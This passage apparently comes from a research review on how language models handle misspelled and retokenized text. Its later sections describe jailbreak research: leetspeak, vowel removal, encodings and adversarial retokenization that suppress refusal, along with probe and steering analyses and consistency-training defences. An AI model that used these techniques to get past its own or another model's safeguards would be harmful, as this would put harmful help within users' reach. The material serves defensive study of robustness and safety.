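| Partial | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Additive | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Baseline ("the") | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Similarity is higher when more of the original tokens remain. When none remain, the altered word is less similar to its clean form than "the" is. The comparison with "the" is somewhat unfair, because "the" and "tasty" are each one token while "taaasty" is three. An unrelated three-token word would be a fairer baseline.

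A second test supports this. Li and colleagues used classifiers that label words as positive or negative, and kept only the words that the classifiers labelled correctly in their clean form. After "intact" typing errors, which leave none of a word's original tokens, the classifiers were right 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. After partial errors, they were right 74% to 79% of the time. At least half of the typing errors were intact ones.

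Extra tokens also seem to make recovery worse. "Amazingggggg" contains one more "gg" token than "amazinggggg", and its vector is further from that of "amazing". For 17 of the 23 words with several such spellings, the spellings with more extra tokens were always less similar to the original word. However, a word's vector is the average over its tokens, so each added "gg" would pull it away from "amazing" even if the model had understood the word perfectly.

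Later models often recover words of the intact type, as Llama2-7B did with misspellings like "develpoment". Part of the contrast may come from the difference in measures, since a word can be readable even when the two vectors are not very similar.

### The altered form is another word

*A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, an older thesis on language software, calls a misspelling like "youneg" for "young" a nonword error. "Form" for "from" is a real-word error, which a dictionary can't detect because "form" is in it. A language model faces a similar difficulty, since its early layers can assemble "form" correctly and only the context shows that the writer meant something else. Which errors count as real words depends on the vocabulary. "Wether" is a real word for a castrated ram, but the thesis notes that most language systems don't include it.

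Typing in Japanese produces many real-word errors. People usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and a program converts it to Japanese characters. If the typist accepts the wrong suggestion, "genzai" can become "original sin" instead of "currently". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 0.609 on clean text and 0.605 with wrong homophones, a loss of one or two questions per model. It fell to 0.562 with swapped keystrokes and 0.542 with replaced keystrokes.

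Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the context preserved enough information to answer. In one example, "original sin" replaced "currently" in a question about which Nintendo console had an eight-button controller in 2024. A model could answer this by ignoring the wrong word, without recovering the right one. The homophones came from a prepared list, so each question may have contained few of them, whereas a mistyped key could affect almost any word. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that models can repair real-word errors.

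The keystroke errors did more damage partly because the conversion program can turn a single typo into text that shares no characters with the intended word. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces two unrelated characters and a stray "k".

### Too many altered words

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models in up to 12 languages, with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. Accuracy fell as the rate rose in every task. The following scores are for the chat version of Gemma-3-4B, averaged over the languages that each task shares with English, German, French and Hindi:

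| Task | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Academic knowledge | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

Zhao and colleagues found that, across the model families, typos hurt performance most in mathematics and least in the sentence task. Some of the robustness in the sentence task may come from guessing, since it has three possible answers and a model that understood nothing would still score about 33. As the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma-3-4B lost more than half of its margin above that score.

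Zhu and colleagues measured a much steeper decline in mathematics. The average accuracy of their four open-weight models fell from 0.549 when 5% of the words had swapped letters to 0.112 when 30% did. They found that most of the failures involved numeric tokens. The rest of the sentence can help a model recover a misspelled "apples", but it rarely reveals how many apples there were. Zhao and colleagues probably saw a smaller decline partly because they left numbers and number words unchanged and never altered the first letter of a word.

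Even a few typos can greatly reduce accuracy. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) misspelled 5% of the words in MMLU questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. With typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini still scored 68.8%, so more than half of its total loss came with the first 5%. If every typo did equal harm, the loss would have been 15 times as large at 75% as at 5%. Something besides the number of typos must affect accuracy, possibly another difference between the clean and the altered prompts.

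### Less familiar languages

The next table shows the share of its clean score that each family lost when Zhao and colleagues added typos to 10% of the words. A negative number means that the score rose:

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
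| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training text and a Latin script. Gemma's results fit this pattern fairly clearly, except in Greek. Qwen, however, lost more in English than in German, French, Arabic or Russian. OLMo lost little in Bengali, but probably because its clean score was only 20.3, not because it is robust. The languages are also hard to compare directly because they appear in different sets of tasks.

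The same group also tested models on harder mathematics, using 60 problems from the American AIME competition in five languages. When the text contained many typos, Qwen3 models again tended to lose more accuracy in Bengali and Russian than in English, German or French.

### Typing errors inside Korean syllables

A Korean typing error can damage a syllable block from the inside. The block 감 ("gam"), for example, contains the jamo ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m), and a typist presses one key for each. Lee and Lee studied five kinds of error:

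| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution of a letter by one on a nearby key | 감 → 검 | Another valid block |
| Deletion of the block's final consonant | 감 → 가 | Another valid block |
| Repetition of a letter | 감 → ㄱ감 | A loose letter beside the block |
| Transposition of letters | 감 → ㄱㅁㅏ | The block falls apart |
| Deletion of a space | 감기가 다 → 감기가다 | Two words run together |

These five kinds of error cover 96.2% of the roughly 730,000 mistakes in a collection of real Korean typing and dictation. Lee and Lee applied each kind separately to the 35,030 questions of KMMLU, a Korean exam benchmark, and left the answer options unchanged. They altered 5% to 25% of the syllables. At 25%, a three-syllable word has about a 58% chance of containing an error.

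The four models tested were EXAONE-3.5 with 2.4 and 7.8 billion parameters, A.X-3.1-Light and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy fell steadily as the error rate rose, by up to 10.0 points for EXAONE-7.8B and 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B. Missing spaces barely affected accuracy, even though they were the most common error in the real data.

Errors that produce another valid Korean syllable block lowered accuracy more than repeated letters did, even though repeated letters look stranger. A.X-3.1-Light scored 49.5% on clean questions, 48.5% with repeated letters, 46.2% with substitutions and 45.6% with missing final consonants. A valid block may lead the model towards the wrong word, as a misspelling that forms another real word does, while a repeated letter leaves the original block in place.

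All four models were less accurate on substitution errors when a Korean correction program processed the questions first. The program repaired some loose letters but often missed errors that formed valid syllable blocks. In one heavily altered question, it changed "accounting information" to "information".

### Do larger models lose less?

Lee and Lee conclude that scale does not make models robust to these errors, while Zhao and colleagues report that larger models are somewhat more robust. Zhao and colleagues' figures for typos in 10% of the words are as follows. The losses in points are calculated from their scores and percentages:

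| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Gemma's relative loss shrinks from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, but both lose almost the same number of points. The relative loss is smaller for the largest model because it starts from a much higher score. Qwen shows no clear benefit from size on either measure.

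In the Korean study, the evidence about size comes mainly from the two EXAONE models. Lee and Lee also tested them on HRM8K, a set of mathematics problems without answer options. The table shows the average loss in points over the five error rates:

| Error | KMMLU, 2.4B | KMMLU, 7.8B | HRM8K, 2.4B | HRM8K, 7.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Final consonant deleted | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
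| Repetition | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Transposition | 3.5 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Space deleted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Misspellings lowered the larger model's score more than the smaller model's on KMMLU, but less on HRM8K. KMMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On clean questions, the smaller model scored 41.9% and the larger one 47.2%. Relative to their margins above 25%, the two models lost about the same from substitutions and missing consonants, and only transposition clearly hurt the larger model more. On HRM8K, where guessing hardly helps, the larger model had a modest advantage with every kind of error.

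The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Size seems to help a little, depending on the task, the error and the measure, but much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost accuracy on the Korean errors.

Other work broadly agrees that larger models cope better. In Tsuji and colleagues' definition task, every model scored 100% without typos, so their scores with typos can be compared directly, and larger models stayed more accurate with up to 16 typos. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found only slight and uneven gains from size. Size also helped modestly when correctly spelled text was split into different tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi found that the relative loss from this retokenization in multilingual mathematics fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as model size increased.

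Training can matter more than size. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on recognizing what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced that of Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size.

### How meaning and a trace of the typo can coexist

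A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and it can represent a word's meaning in one direction and its odd spelling in another. Suppose it had only two numbers, the first for the word's identity and the second for unusual spelling. The clean word might be (5, 0) and the misspelled one (5, 1). Reading the first number gives the same word in both cases, but a probe on the second can always tell them apart. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.98, so even nearly identical hidden states could still contain a trace of the misspelling. Layers add to the hidden state without erasing it, so the trace can persist.

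Lee and Lee looked for such a trace at the last token of each question, after the model had read all the altered words. For each model, they chose the layer ℓ with the highest value of

J(ℓ) = |typo average − clean average|² / (variance of clean + variance of typo),

where the variances are summed over all the numbers in the hidden state. J is large when misspelled questions lie far from clean ones compared with the spread within each group. The chosen layer was 9 or 10 in three models and 18 in Qwen3-4B. Even there, J averaged only 0.164 for transposition and 0.052 for missing consonants, so typos shift the hidden state much less than one question differs from another.

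A small shift can still be easy to detect if it always points the same way. Lee and Lee kept only the part of the typo direction at right angles to the wrong-answer direction. Misspelled questions must shift along this axis on average, because Lee and Lee used that average to construct it. It is more informative that correctly answered questions shift along it too.

They then trained a simple linear probe to distinguish clean from misspelled questions. The probe learned from three kinds of error in a small set of general-knowledge questions, and had to detect the fourth kind in KMMLU. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random misspelled question a higher typo score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5:

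| Error to detect | EXAONE-2.4B | EXAONE-7.8B | A.X-3.1-Light | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.849 |
| Final consonant deleted | 0.885 | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.843 |
| Repetition | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Transposition | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Mean | 0.924 | 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.905 |

The errors share enough of a signal for the probe to detect a kind it wasn't trained on. However, errors that are easier to detect don't necessarily reduce accuracy more. Repeated letters are easier to detect than substitutions but reduce accuracy less.

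The probe may be detecting unusual tokens rather than misspelling itself, since an altered syllable produces both and Lee and Lee did not test clean text with unusual tokenization. This is plausible because Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could barely tell a correct word split into single letters from a misspelled one. Running the Korean probe on retokenized clean questions would show how much of its signal comes from the tokens alone.

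A small experiment by Suresh and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple stories without typos, using one token per character, so a wrong letter changed one token but not how the rest of the text was divided. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. When every word contained a typo, the sixth layer activated nearly 30% more distinct features than on clean text, so the misspellings still affected the model's hidden states.

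Typos also activated more features in Llama-3.1-8B. That result is harder to interpret because an ordinary tokenizer splits misspelled text into more tokens, which can itself activate more features. The feature counts don't show whether either model also represented the intended word. A direct test would try to decode both the intended word and the presence of a typo from the same hidden state.

### Using the signal to trigger reasoning

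Lee and Lee used their probe to decide when a model should reason step by step before answering. The model writes out its reasoning only if the probe's estimated probability of a typo reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold that maximized the difference between the share of misspelled questions flagged and the share of clean questions flagged.

A model can explicitly correct a misspelled word when it reasons in writing. EXAONE-2.4B was asked about an instrument that uses a precise screw, with the word for "screw" misspelled. It chose the wrong option when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it wrote that the word looked like a typo for "screw" and correctly chose the micrometer.

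Reasoning on every question raised accuracy for all four models and all five kinds of error. The selective method kept much of that gain on errors inside syllables and produced about 37% fewer tokens on average. For EXAONE-7.8B, accuracy on transposed letters was 41.4% with direct answers, 44.8% with reasoning on every question and 44.7% with the selective method. Just warning the models about possible typos helped little and made Qwen3-4B perform worse.

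But reasoning also helped on clean questions, so the gains don't show that it repairs typos. The remaining harm is the gap between clean and misspelled questions under the same method. For transposed letters on KMMLU, this gap was:

| Model | Direct answers | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 5.8 points | 4.9 points |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |
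| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 points | 6.2 points |

The gap grew in three of the four models. This makes the Korean results easier to reconcile with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that step-by-step prompting did not reliably restore accuracy and that GPT-5.4 lost more from typos with extended reasoning than without it. Reasoning can improve a model's performance on the task without making it much less sensitive to misspelling.

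To test whether the probe selected the right questions, Lee and Lee compared its selections with the same number chosen at random. They used 7,311 questions that all four models answered correctly in clean form, so any gain had to come from the misspelled versions. The probe had almost no advantage at the lowest error rate and added 0.8 to 2.3 points at the highest. The signal is useful for choosing where to use computation, but most of the benefit comes from the reasoning itself.

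Noticing a typo doesn't guarantee the right answer. In Suresh and colleagues' MMLU test, most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos, but its accuracy still fell from 91.3% to 86.5% when 5% of the words contained a typo.

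## Why can a request with altered spelling be understood but not refused?

A model can recover every word of a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. Chat models learn to refuse in safety training, after they have learned to read, and altering a request's spelling or tokens can make refusal less likely. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed this to mismatched generalization, meaning that a model can read kinds of text that its safety training does not extend to. Models learn to read from an enormous body of text that includes misspellings, leetspeak and codes, but safety training uses a much narrower set of examples.

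Wei and colleagues gave 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and to Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They sorted the replies by hand into answers, refusals and unclear cases, in which the model had misunderstood the request or written about something else:

| Request | GPT-4 answered | GPT-4 refused | GPT-4 unclear | Claude answered | Claude refused | Claude unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 94% | 3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
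| Leetspeak | 9% | 84% | 6% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 81% | 3% | 6% | 91% | 3% |

Altered spelling had little effect on either model. In leetspeak, GPT-4 answered three requests instead of one, and Claude still refused them all.

This study's best evidence for mismatched generalization came from an encoding that hides the letters completely. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the encoded requests and answered 3%. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies and answered 34%, so its better reading created a weakness that the smaller model lacked. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that looks only for fragmented text can flag unusual spelling but can't detect whether the request is harmful.

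They could not inspect the hidden states of these models, so their evidence for the explanation is indirect.

### A request whose text stays the same

A model that answers a harmful request written in leetspeak may have misread it as harmless. Retokenization avoids this ambiguity because it changes how the text is split into tokens but not the text itself, so the meaning stays the same. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) uses it to study refusal, mainly in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Using retokenization as an attack requires control over the tokens the model receives, which is possible with open-weight models and with services that accept token IDs.

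With the usual tokens, the model gave no unsafe replies to 200 harmful requests. When an automated search chose the tokens to weaken refusal, 40% of the replies were unsafe. Random retokenization produced unsafe replies in 22.8% of attempts, so much of the effect doesn't depend on the search.

These rates are probably too high, because an automatic classifier judged the replies. Wolf and colleagues checked 56 replies that it had labelled unsafe and found that only 39 complied with the harmful request. They did this check before correcting an error in their test code. The correction lowered the attack's success rate from 56.5% to 40%.

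They also split tokens in 20 ordinary sentences, one at a time and in every possible place (526 splits in all), and measured how well the base version of OLMo-2-7B predicted the text that followed. Most splits had little effect, and 39% slightly improved the prediction. However, splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon made the correct continuation about 56 times less likely. Two tokenizations of the same text can therefore have very different effects, so some could weaken refusal while doing little harm to comprehension.

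### The refusal probe and the topic probe

To find out what the model still represents under attack, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on hidden states from normally tokenized requests. Both read the last layer at the last position before the reply. The refusal probe distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups, such as fraud and weapons. The table gives their accuracy on 63 harmful requests that they had not seen in training:

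| Tokens | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, with as many tokens as the attack | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Chosen by the attack | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Under attack, the refusal probe classified about two thirds of the harmful requests as harmless. Compared with random retokenization, the attack lowered the refusal probe's accuracy much more but did no additional damage to the topic probe. This is good evidence that the attack selectively weakens the signal the refusal probe uses.

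The topic probe could still identify the topic, though less accurately than before. Always guessing the largest group would score 0.35, so the probe lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. Identifying a broad topic is also easier than identifying every word, so a correct topic doesn't prove that the model fully understood the request.

A related test had the opposite effect by searching for tokens that would mislead the topic probe. The search succeeded on 36 of the 49 requests whose topic the probe had originally identified, while the refusal probe still classified about 90% of the test requests as harmful. Either signal can therefore fail without the other. Wolf and colleagues have not repeated this test since correcting their code.

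They also argue that the attack removes the refusal signal instead of moving it to a direction the probe doesn't read. Their evidence is that refitting the probe didn't help. But they refitted it on normally tokenized requests, and for the original model that recreates the same probe. Training a probe on retokenized requests would be a better test.

A model may still represent a request as harmful when a refusal probe fails. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model interprets the instruction as harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B,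 and suggests that some attacks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

Wolf and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests, but it read a late layer at a position where, according to earlier research, models encode refusal rather than harmfulness. OLMo-2 may therefore still have encoded the harmfulness elsewhere. A second probe at the end of the request, where researchers usually look for the harmfulness signal, could test this.

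### Adding the refusal direction back

If the attack weakens a signal that normally triggers refusal, restoring that signal should bring refusal back. Wolf and colleagues calculated a refusal direction r from normally tokenized requests:

r = average hidden state for harmful requests − average hidden state for harmless requests

They measured r at layer 16 of 32. While the model wrote its reply, they changed the hidden states from the last prompt position onwards:

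h ← h + αr,

where α makes the shift about as large as it is for a typical harmful request.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on the 80 requests for which the attack had produced an unsafe reply. The model then refused 63 of them, and only 4 of the replies were unsafe. A random direction of the same length caused no refusals, and 74 replies remained unsafe. They conclude that the later stages of refusal still work under attack, but the retokenized request doesn't activate them.

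Pushing a model strongly enough towards refusal may prevent an unsafe reply whatever its cause, so the test doesn't prove that the missing signal is the only thing wrong. Adding the same direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests in an earlier version of the experiment, so it is not a practical defence.

### Training a model to ignore the tokenization

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a retokenized prompt as it would to the same prompt with the usual tokens. A frozen copy of the original model provides the target, so the training data doesn't need labels that say which requests are harmful. In one version, the original model reads the usual tokens t₀ and writes a reply y. The trained model reads a different tokenization t of the same prompt, and training minimizes

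loss = sum over positions j of KL(original model given t₀ and y before j, trained model given t and y before j),

where KL measures how far their predictions for the next token differ. Another version matches the two models' hidden states instead of their predictions.

Wolf and colleagues retokenized only the prompt, for a reason they prove mathematically. If the reply has randomly chosen tokens too, the model must predict both the text and the way it is split:

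lowest token-level loss = lowest loss on the text + average entropy of the tokenization.

The entropy measures how unpredictable the tokenization is. A model trained this way also learns to write unusual tokens. In one case, 92% of its output tokens differed from the usual tokenization, compared with fewer than 0.1% when only the prompts were retokenized.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Wolf and colleagues ran a new search against each trained model, so an attack found for the original model didn't give the others an unfair advantage. They also measured how often the models refused safe requests that sound unsafe:

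| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Unsafe replies under attack | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Usual tokens only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Retokenized harmless prompts only, matching predictions | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Retokenized harmless and harmful prompts, matching predictions | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Retokenized harmless and harmful prompts, matching hidden states | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Consistency training with both kinds of prompt nearly eliminated unsafe replies without making the model refuse many more safe requests. Wolf and colleagues had trained the refusal probe on the original model. Without retraining, it correctly classified 92% of attacked harmful requests after the training that matched predictions, and 98% after the training that matched hidden states. The signal it detects therefore still lay in much the same direction as before.

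The training needed tokenizations that differed substantially from the usual one. Milder retokenization left 16.5% of replies unsafe. The version of the training that matches predictions also needed a variety of requests. When Wolf and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-3B on an eighth of the prompts, with eight times as many tokenizations of each, 20.6% of the model's sampled replies under attack were unsafe, compared with 2.2% after training on all the prompts. A version that matches hidden states was much less sensitive to the number of prompts.

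The models lost accuracy on other tasks. The table shows the change in percentage points after training to match predictions, on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions:

| Model | Unsafe replies under attack | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% → 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

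The loss in performance was modest for OLMo-2 but considerable for the two smaller models. Matching hidden states at the last prompt position did even more damage to Gemma-3-4B, lowering its GSM8K score by 54 points. Matching them along the reply as well did less damage, but still lowered every model's IFEval score by more than 10 points. The training also did not reliably protect against attacks that add text to a request, and matching predictions made one such attack more successful against OLMo-2 and Gemma-3.

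### Similar hidden states are not enough

The model trained only on harmless prompts is the most informative case for questions about word recovery. Wolf and colleagues measured how far retokenization moved the hidden state just before the reply:

distance = |h(retokenized) − h(usual)|² / |h(usual)|².

For attacked harmful requests, this distance in the last layer was 0.583 in the original model and 0.133 in the model trained on harmless prompts. That is a drop of more than three quarters, although this training included no harmful requests. Yet unsafe replies under attack fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%. The refusal probe also hardly improved. It classified 33.3% of the attacked requests as harmful, up from 31.7%.

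Retokenization may have contributed little to the small improvement in safety, since training on the usual tokens alone reduced unsafe replies almost as much, to 32.5%. This comparison is only approximate because the two runs also differed in other ways.

A simplified example shows how hidden states can become more similar without restoring refusal. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for the request's content and one for refusal:

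| | Content | Refusal | Distance from usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Retokenized, before training | 4 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Retokenized, after training | 10 | 0 | 0.08 |

Training has removed 80% of the distance by restoring the content, but the refusal signal is still missing. In a real hidden state with thousands of numbers, refusal may account for an even smaller share of the distance.

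When the training data included harmful requests, the distance fell to 0.013 and refusal returned. Harmless prompts had trained the model to read retokenized text but not to refuse it. Similarly, a high similarity score for a scrambled word in *Word Form Matters* may mean that the model has recovered the word's meaning, but it doesn't show that a request containing the word will trigger the usual refusal.

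### From retokenization to altered spelling

Retokenization leaves every letter correct, so it can't show how a model recovers from wrong or missing letters, or whether the model connects "4" with "a" in leetspeak. Wolf and colleagues did not run their probes on misspelled requests, so their figures for refusal and topic signals apply only to retokenization. The figures also come from a single model, OLMo-2-7B, which handles unusual tokens poorly.

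Wolf and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with altered spelling, in which they replaced several characters at random in each harmful request and tokenized the result normally. The original OLMo-2-7B gave unsafe replies to 19.5% of the altered requests, up from none before the change. The consistency-trained models gave unsafe replies to at most 1%, although they had never seen such errors in training. The model trained only on harmless prompts did no better than the original, with 26.5%.

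This transfer suggests that misspelling and retokenization weaken refusal in related ways. That would make sense if models treat correctly spelled words in unusual tokens as misspellings, as Zheng and colleagues proposed. But it does not prove a shared mechanism, because the training might just make refusal harder to disrupt. The trained models did not refuse misspelled ordinary instructions more often, but they refused about 6 percentage points more of the misspelled requests that sound unsafe but are safe.

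The training restored refusal but doesn't seem to have improved the models' reading of misspelled text. Character changes to harmless prompts still changed their answers about as much as they did in the untrained model. This is further evidence that refusal and comprehension can vary separately.

It remains unclear whether altered spelling also weakens a model's recognition of harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery studied this recognition in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), using four older open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They calculated a harmfulness direction by comparing hidden states for harmful questions with those for harmless rewrites of the same questions, then measured how closely requests altered by jailbreaks matched that direction.

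Ball and colleagues tested two alterations, leetspeak and the removal of vowels, on 352 harmful questions. Leetspeak succeeded 7% to 19% of the time and vowel removal 4% to 18%. These rates may be too high, because the researchers used the higher of two automatic judges' scores. They excluded both alterations from their analysis of harmfulness because these succeeded too rarely. Their finding that many successful attacks weaken the harmfulness signal therefore comes from other kinds of prompt and may not hold for altered spelling.

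### Is partial recovery the most dangerous kind?

Mismatched generalization suggests that the risk should be greatest when a model recovers enough of a request to understand it but not enough to refuse it. The chance of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(understood) × P(not refused, if understood).

With normal spelling, a well-trained model understands nearly every request and refuses most harmful ones. When the spelling is very heavily altered, the model understands too little to give a useful answer. The risk of a harmful answer can be highest between these extremes if, as alteration increases, the model stops refusing requests before it stops understanding them.

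The results of retokenizing OLMo-2 fit this prediction. The model's refusal signal weakened sharply while the topic remained fairly readable, and the model gave far more unsafe replies. Misspelled requests also led to more unsafe replies, which fits the prediction, but there was no measure of how well the model understood them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's responses to encoded requests support the other half of the prediction, that a model must be able to read a request to answer it.

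Maddula's results for five small models are less favourable. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help:

| Model | Plain text | Leetspeak | Cyrillic look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 8.3% | 58.7% |

Leetspeak reduced harmful answers in every model, often because the model couldn't read the request. Together, the five models gave 343 harmful answers to plain requests. When the same requests were written in leetspeak, the models failed to understand them in 242 of these cases and responded safely in only 67. If a test counted only harmful answers, most of this decline would look like better safety.

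Gemma 2 9B misunderstood only 3% of the leetspeak requests but gave far fewer harmful answers to them than to plain text, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the drop. It evidently recovered enough of the meaning to refuse as well as to understand. The unusual spelling may even have made the requests seem more suspicious, since models can retain a trace of a misspelling after recovering the word. But some of the refusals may have been short, and short refusals don't show that the model understood the request. The emojis in the leetspeak prompts may also have contributed. When Maddula kept the normal spelling but added emojis and rephrased the requests as questions, Gemma's rate of harmful answers fell to 0.3%.

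Cyrillic look-alikes are a better test because all five models understood most of the altered requests. The rate of harmful answers rose slightly in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but neither increase was statistically significant. In 46 of the 1,157 cases where a model had not given harmful help in response to plain text, it gave harmful help when the request contained look-alikes. The look-alikes also turned 82 harmful answers into safe responses. Maddula collected only one reply per prompt, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

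The hypothesis therefore describes a real risk in some models, but it doesn't hold for all of them. A model must understand a request to give a deliberately harmful answer, but altered spelling doesn't always make refusal fail before comprehension does. Whether it does probably depends on the model's safety training and on the kind of alteration.

A direct test would gradually increase the misspelling or leetspeak in harmful and harmless requests and compare the same model's replies to both. The replies to harmless requests would show how much the model still understands, which Maddula's experiment could not measure separately. Applying the refusal and topic probes to the same prompts would show whether the refusal signal disappears while the meaning is still readable.
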